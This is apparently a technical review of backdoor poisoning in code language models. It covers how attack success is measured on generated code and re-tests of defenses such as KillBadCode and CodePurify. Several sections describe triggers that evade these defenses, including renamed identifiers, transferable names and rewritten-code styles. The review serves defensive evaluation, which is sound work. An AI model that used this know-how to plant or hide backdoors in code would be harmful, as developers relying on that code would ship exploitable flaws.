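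| Trigger | NPV, k = 10 | NPV, k = 50 | ASR-D, k = 10 | ASR-D, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 99.9555% | 99.9557% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Grammar-based | 99.9568% | 99.9568% | 100% | 50% |
| Fixed | 99.9076% | 99.9176% | 100% | 100% |

For the grammar-based trigger, the NPV implies a recall of about 96%, whether the filter removed 1.5% or 15% of the data. With k = 10, the attack still worked on every triggered input counted. With k = 50, the ASR-D was half as high, although the NPV was the same to four decimal places.

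The ASR-Ds are rough, however. All six are multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from as few as eight triggered inputs. In that case, the drop from 100% to 50% would be a difference of four inputs, which chance variation between training runs could also produce.

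## How is attack success measured when the output is generated code?

A defect detector outputs "defective" or "non-defective", which an evaluator can compare directly with the target output. When a model generates code, the attacker usually wants the program to have a certain property, such as a specific security flaw. The same flaw can be written in many ways, so the evaluator needs a procedure for deciding whether the program contains it.

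### Four ways to recognize a flaw

| Judge | What it examines | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or pattern matching | The text of the program | The same flaw written differently | Harmless code that fits the pattern |
| Static analysis | The code's structure, without running it | A missing check, or a flaw that depends on values at run time | Risky-looking code that is safe in context |
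| Tests or exploits | The running program | A flaw that no test covers, or any flaw in a program that won't start | A program that fails a security test because it is broken |
| Language model as judge | The code and the task description | A flaw the model overlooks | A weakness that nobody could exploit in context |

Pattern matching works well when the target is a fixed and unusual string, such as a particular web address, but less well when the target is a flaw. For example, searching the generated code for `md5(` is a less reliable way to check whether it stores passwords with MD5, an outdated hash function that is too fast to protect them.

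| Generated line | Flawed? | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| `stored = hashlib.md5(password).hexdigest()` | Yes | Yes |
| `stored = hashlib.new("md5", password).hexdigest()` | Yes | No |
| `cache_name = hashlib.md5(thumbnail).hexdigest()` | No | Yes |

The first two lines compute the same value. The third uses its hash only to name a cached picture, so a weak hash does no harm. If a defense made the model switch from the first line to the second, the measured ASR would fall to zero even though the flaw remained.

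Static analyzers apply more general rules, but many flaws consist of something absent. *SPLASH* (2026) notes that such flaws, including missing input validation and missing authorization checks, often leave no pattern for a rule to match. Analyzers can also fail to follow data through a program. In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) show a function that decodes a login token with Python's pickle module, which can run code hidden in the token. The analyzer Bandit and the language model GPT-4o flagged the function, but CodeQL, another analyzer, found nothing because it couldn't follow the data through the error handling.

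Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, measured how often static analyzers make such errors. One reviewer checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o for the flaw that each task was designed to provoke, and a second reviewer checked 108 of them. They found the flaw in 39% of the programs. CodeQL detected 34% of the flawed programs, and 67% of its alarms were correct. Semgrep detected 54% of them, and 52% of its alarms were correct.

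Semgrep rated 60% of the programs secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, even though its recall and precision imply about 194 missed flaws and 210 false alarms. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, so the overall result makes Semgrep look more accurate than it is.

Analyzers did better in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), where human experts agreed with the combined verdict of three automated tools on 87.3% of 300 snippets. Agreement was 94.2% for injection flaws, which have clear syntactic patterns, but 78.1% for path traversal, where a program lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. An analyzer's accuracy therefore depends heavily on which flaw the attacker chooses.

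Running the program gives more direct evidence than static analysis. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026) compared analyzers with the security tests in the SecEvalPlus benchmark. Among programs that worked but failed a security test, Semgrep and Bandit flagged only 4.2 to 5.6%, depending on the model that wrote the code.

Results can also be misleading when a defense uses the same analyzer as the evaluator. Lunghi and colleagues gave models analyzer warnings to help them write safer code. On *RiskyPy*, a set of 73 Python tasks designed to produce such warnings, this feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons. A separate judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two of them.

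### How far do judges agree?

That separate judge was the language model GPT-5.1, which rated a program insecure if it contained a flaw exploitable in the context of the task. To validate it, Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers with seven and eight years of experience to label the same 50 programs independently.

The engineers agreed on only 33 of the 50. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

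κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One engineer rated 60% of the programs secure and the other rated 34% secure. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.60 × 0.34 + 0.40 × 0.66 = 46.8% of the programs. They actually agreed on 66%, so kappa is (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468), or about 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

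The language model agreed with one engineer on 74% of the 50 programs and with the other on 72%, more often than the engineers agreed with each other. Where the engineers agreed, the model gave the same label in about 85% of cases. This supports using the model as a substitute for one engineer, but it doesn't show that its labels are correct. The engineers differed mostly in strictness, with the same engineer rating the program secure in 15 of the 17 disputed cases. If these programs were responses to triggered prompts, one engineer would report a flaw rate of 40% and the other 66%.

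Agreement is higher when the question is narrower. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a language model to check whether a reported finding matched the evidence for a known vulnerability. Two human annotators agreed on all 50 sampled findings, and the model's answers matched theirs on 48. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers, who looked for one named flaw per program, reached a kappa of 0.94. Evaluators of backdoors know the target flaw, so they can ask whether it is present instead of whether the program is secure.

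### How much does the trigger add?

Code models often write insecure code without any trigger. In the experiments by Lunghi and colleagues, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs for SecEvalPlus failed at least one security test. On BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, exploits succeeded against 41% of the working applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. An ASR that counted every insecure program as a success would be high for these models even if nobody had poisoned them.

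The evaluator should therefore run each prompt twice, with and without the trigger, and look for the target flaw both times:

trigger effect = flaw rate with the trigger − flaw rate without it

Matching the prompts matters because code for some tasks is much more likely to contain a given flaw. If the triggered prompts were mostly about databases and the untriggered ones about sorting lists, the difference in flaw rates would partly reflect the tasks.

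For example, suppose that an evaluator tests 100 pairs of prompts. The flaw appears in both programs for 40 pairs, only with the trigger for 35, only without it for 5, and in neither program for 20. The ASR is 75%, but the flaw rate without the trigger is 45%, so the trigger adds 30 percentage points. Only the pairs with different outcomes contribute to this effect. If u pairs have the flaw only with the trigger, v only without it, and n is the number of pairs, an approximate 95% interval is

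(u − v)/n ± 1.96 × √(u + v − (u − v)²/n) / n.

Here that gives 30 ± 11 points. As with classifiers, the evaluator should repeat the comparison with a clean model.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't fully correct for an inaccurate judge. If the judge makes errors at the same rates with and without the trigger, then

measured effect = (recall − false positive rate) × true effect.

Firouzi and Ghafari's figures imply a false positive rate of about 32% for Semgrep and 11% for CodeQL. The factor in brackets is then about 0.22 for Semgrep and 0.23 for CodeQL, so a trigger that really added 50 points would appear to add only 11 or 12. These figures are averages over many flaws, but a backdoor usually produces one particular flaw, which an analyzer may nearly always catch or nearly always miss. Running the analyzer on several handwritten versions of the target flaw before the experiment would show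 which to expect.

### Working code and secure code

The usual measure of whether generated code works is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs for a task passes all its tests. If a model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass, then for k programs drawn at random from the n,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. With n = 10 and c = 3, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. A large k suits a developer who can test several candidates and keep one that works. But ordinary tests rarely expose a security flaw, so a high pass@5 offers little reassurance about a backdoor to someone who accepts the first program that runs.

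Secure-pass@k adds the requirement that the same program contain no vulnerability. Evaluators can't calculate it from separate scores for function and security. If a share f of programs work and a share s are secure, the share that are both can lie anywhere between

max(0, f + s − 1) and min(f, s).

If 70% of a model's outputs work correctly and 70% are secure, the share that are both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Many researchers nevertheless measure correctness and security on different datasets. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) shows how this can mislead. In one example, a model using CodeGuard+, a method for making models write safer code, responded to a file-handling task with only import statements and an empty function declaration, which contained no vulnerability but did nothing.

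The same problem affects tests that attack the running program. BaxBench requires applications to accept connections from outside their container, but Semgrep warns against that setting. Models that followed the warning wrote applications that refused outside connections, so the exploits could not reach them. The table shows the results of Lunghi and colleagues for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

| Method | Works | Exploit succeeds | Works and resists exploits |
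|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 65.9% | 32.1% | 38.9% |
| Warnings during generation | 48.0% | 22.2% | 28.6% |
| Repeated repair with analyzer reports | 2.4% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

Judged only by the success of exploits, the last method would be perfect.

A backdoor defense could likewise appear to work by breaking the programs that the trigger affects. Evaluators should therefore run functional tests on the triggered outputs too, and report how many both work and contain the target flaw, since developers are most likely to keep those programs. If the defense succeeds, the model should produce working programs without the flaw instead.

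Requiring a program to pass every test may be too strict a standard for usefulness, because a developer can often fix one small mistake. Dai and colleagues propose a score called SAFE, which gives each secure program a credit of (e^q − 1)/(e − 1), where q is the share of its tests that it passes. A secure program that passes half its tests gets about 0.38, and an insecure program gets zero.

Security checks can also be too strict. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) count a program as secure and functional only if it passes CodeQL, Bandit, a GPT-4o review and the benchmark's tests. This rule catches flaws that a single check misses, but it also rejects a sound program if any one check raises a false alarm. If three checks each wrongly rejected 10% of sound programs independently, the rule would reject 27% of them.

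### Recurring pitfalls

In their position paper, Tessa and colleagues describe five recurring problems in research on secure code generation, including that studies score function and security separately and rely on static analyzers. To illustrate the first problem, they cite SVEN, a method that steers models toward secure code. SVEN's security rate was 71.91%, but its secure-pass@1 was only 29.14%.

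Another problem is that researchers mostly use cooperative, well-formed prompts. The effect is mild in the paper's own example, where rewriting a prompt as a student's question lowered the measured security of SafeCoder, a model trained to write safer code, from 89.0% to 86.3%. A similar check for backdoors would keep the trigger but vary the wording around it.

Evaluation methods also differ too much for their results to be compared. SVEN's evaluation used CodeQL on 60 scenarios, while the evaluation of PromSec, a prompt-rewriting method, used Bandit and another analyzer on its own datasets. A security rate of 80% therefore means different things in the two evaluations, as would an ASR of 80% based on a text pattern in one evaluation and on working exploits in another.

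The fifth problem covers weaknesses inherited from language-model research: benchmark tasks that appear in the training data, unverified datasets, training on model-written examples, and conclusions about large models drawn from small ones. Memorized benchmark solutions could raise or lower the flaw rate measured without the trigger, depending on whether those solutions were insecure or secure. Tessa and colleagues present several of their concerns as hypotheses, and the evidence is much stronger for separate scoring and analyzer errors than for the rest.

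### Measuring backdoors in customized coding models

In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in customized assistants, which users build by giving an existing model written instructions. The backdoor is a rule hidden in those instructions, and the model's weights stay the same. The researchers used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large 3, and defined success separately for each task.

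| Task | The attack succeeds if | Clean performance | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | The model calls vulnerable code "safe" | Accuracy | 92.7% |
| Comment generation | The comment contains the attacker's web address | Quality score from GPT-5.2 | 94.5% |
| Code generation, cross-site scripting | The program matches a text pattern | Pass@1 | 88.7% |
| Code generation, SQL injection | The program matches a text pattern | Pass@1 | 57.5% |

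Cross-site scripting lets an attacker put a script into a web page that others view, and SQL injection lets user input alter a database command.

As a control, Chen and colleagues also gave the triggered inputs to assistants with ordinary instructions, which produced the target output in at most 7.5% of cases for any model and task. The high ASRs therefore come mainly from the hidden instructions. For code generation, however, the baseline is low partly because the patterns are narrow, and insecure programs that don't match them count as clean.

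The pattern for cross-site scripting matches a page template that the program creates and renders in a single expression. It would miss the same flaw spread over two lines, and it would flag a template with protective escaping switched on. The printed pattern for SQL injection requires a plus sign after the word SELECT, as in code that joins pieces of text into a query. But Chen and colleagues describe the target flaw as a placeholder wrongly treated as ordinary text, which needs no plus sign. If they used the printed pattern, the ASR of 57.5% may be too low.

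They measured pass@1 on clean inputs and ASR on triggered ones, so the results don't show how many of the flawed programs worked.

For comment generation, the trigger was an import of Flask, a Python web framework, and all 72 samples contained it. Chen and colleagues therefore measured false triggers on a separate set of 28 samples without Flask. These are different programs, so the comparison is less closely matched than one that replaced the import in the same code.

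With 28 samples, each false trigger changes the rate by 3.6 points. If none occurs, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 10%. An assistant that inserted the attacker's address into 5% of ordinary comments would have a 24% chance of producing no false triggers in this test. A reported rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that users would never notice the backdoor.

The actual set may have been slightly smaller than 28 samples. Chen and colleagues report a false-trigger rate of 18.5% for Mistral, which matches 5/27 but no whole number out of 28. The approximate 95% interval for 5/27 is 8% to 37%. Mistral's ASR of 85.2% on the same task matches 23/27 but no whole number out of 72, so the ASRs may also come from a smaller set than the description suggests.

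### Scoring a defense that points to the malicious output

A defense for generated code can point to the suspicious part of a program instead of classifying the whole program. *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreqRank, which does this by looking for text that recurs across a model's outputs. FreqRank makes ten versions of a prompt by inserting different snippets and runs the model on each. It then collects the strings that the outputs share, keeps the ten longest and ranks them by how many outputs contain them. If a backdoor always inserts the same line, that line should rank near the top.

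Borana and colleagues first tested the backdoors on 952 prompts per task, with and without the trigger. Averaged over nine models, the target string appeared in 86.6% of outputs when the prompt contained the trigger and 4.1% when it did not. Exact matching works here because the targets were fixed phrases, such as `benign = 1/0`.

FreqRank was scored on 100 triggered samples for each model by where the malicious string appeared in its ranked list. The string came first in 69.1% of cases and among the first five in 98%. Sorting by length alone put it first in 33.1%. The top-five score assumes that a developer will read up to five strings for every output and recognize the malicious one.

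Every sample in this test contained the trigger, so the scores don't include a false alarm rate. Outputs from a clean model also share strings, such as common import lines, and FreqRank would rank those too. Borana and colleagues describe an automatic check that inserts the suspected trigger into new prompts to see whether the suspicious string returns, but the ranking scores don't measure how often that check would wrongly flag a clean model. The method also depends on repeated text. They acknowledge that it may miss a backdoor that deletes a line, and a flaw written differently each time would also be hard to find.

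Borana and colleagues score how well the trigger is located in the input over ten random draws of prompts whose outputs contained the malicious string. Each draw earns three points if the trigger ranks first, two if second and one if third to fifth. They call the trigger accurately isolated when the total exceeds 15 out of 30. By that standard, four prompts were enough even when half of the pool had no trigger. But a total of 18 could mean six first places and four draws with the trigger outside the top five, so the success rate at each rank would be easier to interpret than the combined score.

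## Do published defense results hold up when others re-test them?

Published results for backdoor defenses seem to hold up for the triggers the developers had in mind, but much less well for others. The clearest case is KillBadCode, which filters training data. When independent researchers ran it on poisoned datasets, it found nearly every sample with a dead-code trigger, but only about a fifth of the samples in which an attacker had renamed variables to suit the surrounding code.

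Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, obtained this result with triggers that keep working when the victim's training data differs from the attacker's. In their study of natural backdoors, Chen and colleagues tested KillBadCode, CodePurify, DeCE and the unlearning step of EliBadCode on unpoisoned models. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* covers triggers made of rewritten code. It tests none of these four defenses, but its results for more general detectors show how much a change of trigger can affect detection.

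### Four defenses and four evaluations

To find the trigger in an input, CodePurify masks each identifier and each statement in turn and records how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. If the change for one element stands out from the rest, CodePurify uses CodeBERT to replace that element.

EliBadCode searches for a trigger using only tokens that are legal in variable names, and then applies unlearning to whatever it finds.

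KillBadCode looks for out-of-place tokens in the training data with an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the few before it.

DeCE softens the labels in the training loss and uses an artificial "deceptive" distribution to limit the gradient, which determines how much each sample changes the model's weights. This should reduce the influence of a few poisoned samples.

The next table compares CodePurify's original evaluation with the three later studies.

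| | CodePurify's own tests | Natural triggers | Transferable triggers | Rewritten-code triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the four defenses | CodePurify | All four | KillBadCode | None |
| Tasks | Defect detection, clone detection, repair | Defect detection, search, summarization, repair | Method names, summarization | Defect detection, clone detection, translation, repair |
| Models | CodeBERT, CodeT5 | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder | PLBART, CodeT5 | CodeBERT, CodeT5, StarCoder |
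| Triggers | Dead code, renamed identifiers | Strings found by searching clean models | Dead code, AFRAIDOOR, transferable names | Rewritten code, dead code, AFRAIDOOR, altered names |
| Poisoning rates | 1%, 5% | None | 5% | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Other defenses | Spectral method, Activation Clustering, ONION, OSeqL | Activation Clustering | Spectral method, ONION | Spectral method, Activation Clustering, BadActs, DAN |
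| Main metrics | ASR under defense, clean performance | ASR or search rank, clean performance | Recall, F1, ASR under defense | True and false positive rates |
| Attacker adapted to one of the four defenses | No | No | No | No |

Chang and colleagues come closest to simulating an adaptive attacker because they design their triggers to be inconspicuous, but they do not optimize those triggers against KillBadCode itself.

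### CodePurify's own results

*CodePurify* reports results for 48 combinations of task, model, attack and poisoning rate. The table averages these results over the four attacks and two rates. Clean scores are accuracy for the two detection tasks and BLEU for repair.

| Task and model | ASR, no defense | ASR, best other defense | ASR, CodePurify | Clean score without and with CodePurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
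| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.9% | 63.8% (OSeqL) | 44.2% | 62.52 → 62.29 |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.1% | 64.2% (ONION) | 4.3% | 60.54 → 59.56 |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100% | 57.3% (OSeqL) | 18.0% | 96.93 → 96.62 |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100% | 57.3% (OSeqL) | 16.9% | 97.31 → 95.82 |
| Repair, CodeBERT | 99.5% | 14.6% (Activation Clustering) | 2.4% | 83.29 → 83.14 |
| Repair, CodeT5 | 99.0% | 14.7% (Activation Clustering) | 2.6% | 83.59 → 83.45 |

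ONION, a defense for ordinary text, deletes words that look out of place. OSeqL cannot handle repair, so the developers left it out of that task.

CodePurify has the lowest average in every row, with little loss of clean performance. The improvements of "at least 40%, 40%, and 12%" given in the abstract for the three tasks are rounded averages of percentage-point differences. For defect detection, the gain over the best other defense was 19.6 points with CodeBERT and 59.9 with CodeT5. OSeqL did slightly better than CodePurify in 4 of the 32 classification settings.

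The defect-detection results are hard to interpret without a false-trigger rate. The developers added triggers to all 1,255 defective test functions, including any that the model would have classified as safe anyway. If CodeBERT's error rate were the same for both classes, it would miss about 37% of defective functions with no trigger present. CodePurify could then have removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect even with an ASR of 44.2%.

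CodeT5's 4.3% is surprisingly low because it means the model classified about 96% of the cleaned functions as defective, although its overall accuracy is only about 60%. If CodeT5 also classifies 96% of ordinary defective functions as defective, it can correctly classify only about 31% of the sound ones. Otherwise, CodePurify's replacements must themselves make the model more likely to predict "defective". Either way, the gap between the two models may have little to do with how well CodePurify finds triggers.

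Clone detection has a milder form of this problem, in which ordinary errors can look like triggered backdoors. CodeBERT made about 307 errors on 10,000 clean pairs, of which 1,329 were true clones. The false-trigger rate could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of the errors were missed clones, to 23%, if all of them were. The repair results are the strongest evidence for CodePurify because the target output is a particular infinite loop that a model is unlikely to write by accident.

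### Could someone else reproduce CodePurify?

The published description of CodePurify's detection rule seems to contain an error that matters for anyone trying to re-test it. Let I_i be the change in the model's confidence when CodePurify masks element i. The rule turns these changes into shares P_i and calculates their entropy H, which is high when the shares are even:

P_i = e^(I_i) / Σ_j e^(I_j)

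H = −Σ_i P_i log P_i

According to *CodePurify*, an input is poisoned if its entropy is below a threshold, which a defender without clean samples can set to 0.1. But masking an element can change the model's confidence by at most 1, so with natural logarithms any function with two or more maskable elements has an entropy of at least 0.58. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore flag almost no inputs.

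The printed formula also depends more on the length of the code than on the trigger. H is 3.00 for a function with 20 equally influential elements and 3.69 for one with 40. If one of the 20 elements has the largest possible influence and the other 19 have none, H only falls to 2.95.

The reported effect of changing the threshold t doesn't fit the rule either. Under the rule, a higher threshold should make CodePurify alter more clean inputs, but clean accuracy rose as t went from 0 to 0.1. The developers' software probably calculates something different from the printed formula, so a group that built its own version from the paper could get poor results without having tested the real defense.

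The paper makes a similar slip when it recommends a simplified version for attacks that insert statements. The version it recommends masks only identifiers, and was much weaker against dead code in the paper's own experiments.

The choice of triggers also favors CodePurify. Each of the four attacks puts its trigger in one statement or one identifier, which are the units CodePurify masks. AFRAIDOOR can rename several variables in a function, so masking one of them may leave enough of the trigger for the attack to work. The paper cites AFRAIDOOR but does not test it.

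### KillBadCode against triggers that blend in

Chang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data in three Python datasets. The attacker prepared triggers using one dataset, and the victim trained on the same or a different one. The next table gives the range of recall for CodeT5 across the three victim datasets and both tasks.

| Trigger | Spectral method | ONION | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
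| Fixed dead code | 16–39% | 19–46% | 100% |
| Grammar-based dead code | 12–35% | 16–40% | 100% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 2–11% | 4–16% | 23–29% |
| Transferable names | 1–5% | 2–7% | 18–24% |

Neither kind of dead-code trigger worked at all after filtering with KillBadCode, but the transferable triggers still worked on an average of 73.2% of triggered inputs when the attacker's and victim's datasets differed.

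The dead-code result is good evidence for KillBadCode. Chang and colleagues share no authors with the KillBadCode paper, and they had every reason to look for weaknesses. But perfect recall had a cost, which we can work out from the F1 scores. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

For fixed triggers, KillBadCode's precision works out to 21 to 29%. At a 5% poisoning rate, it must have discarded about 13 to 19% of the clean functions along with the poisoned ones.

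Against the transferable triggers, KillBadCode's precision was only 4 to 9%. Discarding samples at random would give 5%, so it was at best slightly better than chance. For method names on the smallest dataset, it removed about 19% of all samples and 23% of the poisoned ones, so the poisoning rate fell only from 5% to about 4.7%. On that dataset, the attack's success rate against PLBART fell from 76.9% to 70.2%.

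KillBadCode also missed at least 70% of the samples from AFRAIDOOR, a 2023 attack, so the weakness is not specific to the new attack. A test limited to dead code would not have revealed it, because only the renaming attacks use triggers chosen to fit their context.

### Triggers made by rewriting code

Some backdoor triggers are uncommon ways of writing ordinary code, so a defense has no extra statement to delete or strange name to replace. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* compares these triggers with dead-code triggers at a 10% poisoning rate. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned samples a detector flagged, followed by the share of clean samples it flagged. BadActs and DAN look for samples that produce different activity inside the model than clean samples do.

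| Detector | CodeT5, dead code | CodeT5, rewritten code | StarCoder, dead code | StarCoder, rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 40.0 / 26.3% | 16.1 / 23.2% | 100 / 0% | 48.4 / 26.5% |
| Spectral method | 43.6 / 4.4% | 19.5 / 4.1% | 23.2 / 3.6% | 30.3 / 3.3% |
| BadActs | 51.6 / 4.7% | 16.9 / 3.9% | 62.4 / 4.8% | 2.4 / 4.7% |
| DAN | 73.2 / 4.4% | 21.1 / 3.7% | 62.4 / 4.7% | 3.5 / 4.6% |

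On average, the detectors found 18.4% of the rewritten samples for CodeT5 and 21.1% for StarCoder, compared with 52.1% and 62.0% of the dead-code samples. In three of the eight tests with rewritten code, the detector flagged a larger share of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones. For StarCoder, however, the spectral method did better on rewritten code than on dead code.

The study's headline figure of 25.13% is ambiguous. It is the amount by which detection rates fall below those for other attacks in the abstract, but an upper limit on the average detection rate in the discussion of CodeBERT.

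The study also tested two ways of standardizing code style before training. With one of the loop triggers, CodeBERT had an ASR of 89.1% at a 5% poisoning rate. Rewriting these loops in an equivalent form cut the ASR to 7.2%. Standardizing an unrelated feature left it at 89.0%, and choosing the attacker's style as the standard raised it to 99.2%. This defense therefore works well if the defender happens to standardize the feature used as the trigger, but can strengthen the attack if the defender picks the attacker's style.

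Rewriting the code with a large language model disrupted 48% to 77% of these triggers, depending on the model, and at least 93% of the dead-code triggers. These percentages do not measure how often a model trained on the rewritten data would still give the target output.

Some of the study's undefended results vary widely for no clear reason. For the same loop trigger in CodeBERT at a 1% poisoning rate, the ASR is 86.3% in the experiment on code style and 58.6% in an experiment on combined triggers, though both appear to use the Devign dataset. If a defense lowered the ASR by 25 points in a single run, the drop could therefore be due to this variation rather than the defense.

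KillBadCode and CodePurify might do better or worse than these detectors. CodePurify masks whole statements, so it might remove a rewritten loop, but a style that runs through the entire function would span more than one statement.

### Natural backdoors, where there is no poison to find

Chen and colleagues looked for natural backdoors in 44 settings. They used EliBadCode's search on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder with twelve target outputs each, and on small versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder with four each. They then applied each defense, in its original configuration, to the first three models and tested the defended models with the triggers they had found in the undefended ones.

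The table gives the ASR for every task except search, where it gives the triggered snippet's average rank as a percentage of the list (higher is better for the defender).

| Task and model | No defense | Activation Clustering | KillBadCode | DeCE | CodePurify | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 37.7 | 23.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 6.4 | 11.9 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
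| Defect detection, UniXcoder | 68.1 | 28.7 | 62.5 | 68.4 | 29.1 | 1.2 |
| Summarization, CodeBERT | 8.3 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 7.35 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Summarization, CodeT5 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 9.4 | 18.3 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Summarization, UniXcoder | 3.0 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Repair, CodeBERT | 5.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Repair, CodeT5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Repair, UniXcoder | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
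| Search rank, CodeBERT | 27.2 | 34.3 | 33.6 | 35.7 | 37.1 | 49.3 |
| Search rank, CodeT5 | 28.1 | 30.8 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 46.9 |
| Search rank, UniXcoder | 26.5 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 38.2 | 49.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that only unlearning helps consistently. This is fair for DeCE, which improved 6 of the 12 results, and for Activation Clustering and KillBadCode, which improved 8 and 9. But it understates CodePurify, which improved 11, with the remaining result rising only from 3.0% to 3.6%. CodePurify is better described as incomplete than inconsistent, because it left UniXcoder with an ASR of 29.1% on defect detection.

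Many of the differences are too small to interpret without repeated training runs, especially in repair, where the undefended ASR never exceeds 5.9%. For defect detection, Chen and colleagues retrained CodeBERT as a control, changing the batch size, learning rate and five other settings, and the natural triggers' ASR stayed around 40%. KillBadCode's 43.6% is close to that, so the increase from 37.7% may come from retraining alone. DeCE's 47.1% is somewhat further from 40%.

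Filters may struggle with natural triggers because these change a function's internal representation less than planted triggers do. In CodeBERT's last layer, natural triggers moved the representation by an average distance of 2.82, compared with 7.82 for planted ones. Samples with natural triggers therefore stay mixed in with ordinary samples, and clustering cannot separate them.

Chen and colleagues also found that every trigger they examined contained at least one token whose association with the target output in the training data was unusually strong. In code search, one trigger included the word "filename", which is common in functions that match queries about files. Removing that word weakened the trigger, changing the triggered snippet's average rank from 31.0% to 40.9%. The word occurs in 9,218 Python functions in the dataset, so there is no small set of bad samples for KillBadCode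 to discard.

### Was the test fair to unlearning?

Unlearning had an advantage over the other defenses. Chen and colleagues used EliBadCode's search to find the test triggers, and the unlearning step trains the model to ignore triggers found by that same search. The low scores show that unlearning can remove a known trigger, but not that it removes triggers the search did not find.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the concern but argue that the triggers come from bias in the data and not from the search method, that unlearning also beats defenses unrelated to the search, and that other search strategies find effective triggers too. None of these arguments removes the advantage. The last one adds to the concern, because it means a model can have more triggers than EliBadCode finds. Chen and colleagues themselves say that an overlooked trigger might still work almost as well after unlearning.

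Search results varied considerably when the same study ran EliBadCode on CodeBERT for defect detection in a second experiment. For one target label, the trigger worked on 9.3% of inputs, compared with 18.1% in the first experiment. For the other, the average was 32.5%, compared with 57.2%, although the 32.5% average covers several triggers. ScanNBT, a new search method that Chen and colleagues introduce, found a much more varied set of triggers in about the same time. A fairer test would try ScanNBT's triggers on the unlearned models or run a new search on those models.

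Shared authorship is another reason for caution. Yuchen Chen, Weisong Sun, Chunrong Fang and several of their coauthors also developed EliBadCode and KillBadCode, so the study is an outside test only of CodePurify and DeCE. There is no sign of general favoritism, since KillBadCode did poorly, but EliBadCode came out best in a test built with the group's own tool.

### Should a defense against poisoning stop natural triggers?

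The developers of a training-data filter could object that a clean dataset contains no poison, so a filter that finds none has worked correctly. They would be right that KillBadCode's 43.6% on natural triggers is no reason to doubt that it finds dead code, which Chang and colleagues confirmed it does. Chen and colleagues, some of whom developed KillBadCode, similarly write that natural triggers lack the distinct anomalies these defenses look for.

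The objection is weaker for CodePurify and EliBadCode. Both examine how the model responds to parts of its input, and that response doesn't depend on whether someone planted the trigger. It is therefore reasonable to expect them to work on natural triggers, and they did better than the other defenses.

If DeCE really does make CodeBERT easier to fool with an odd variable name, a developer should know about that side effect before using it, whatever DeCE was built for. A mismatch between a defense's purpose and the test also cannot explain KillBadCode's results against AFRAIDOOR and the transferable names, because attackers plant those triggers in the training data, which is the problem KillBadCode is meant to solve.

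### Which results are comparable?

A defense's score or rank can change because the attack, the settings or the metric changed. Only a change caused by the attack is direct evidence that the defense fails against a new threat.

Chang and colleagues used the same datasets, poisoning rate and metric for each trigger, so the drop in KillBadCode's recall from 100% to about 20% comes from the change of attack.

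In summarization, Chang and colleagues report that the spectral method had a recall of 16 to 22% on samples with fixed dead code, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported about 95% at the same poisoning rate. Differences in the datasets and in the method's settings could both contribute to the gap. Le and colleagues' re-tuning experiments showed that settings can change results substantially.

Changing only the poisoning rate can change whether a defense appears to work. The *CodePurify* paper tested Activation Clustering as a defense against grammar-based triggers in a CodeT5 repair model. After the defense was applied, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.4% at a 5% poisoning rate and 97.4% at a 1% poisoning rate.

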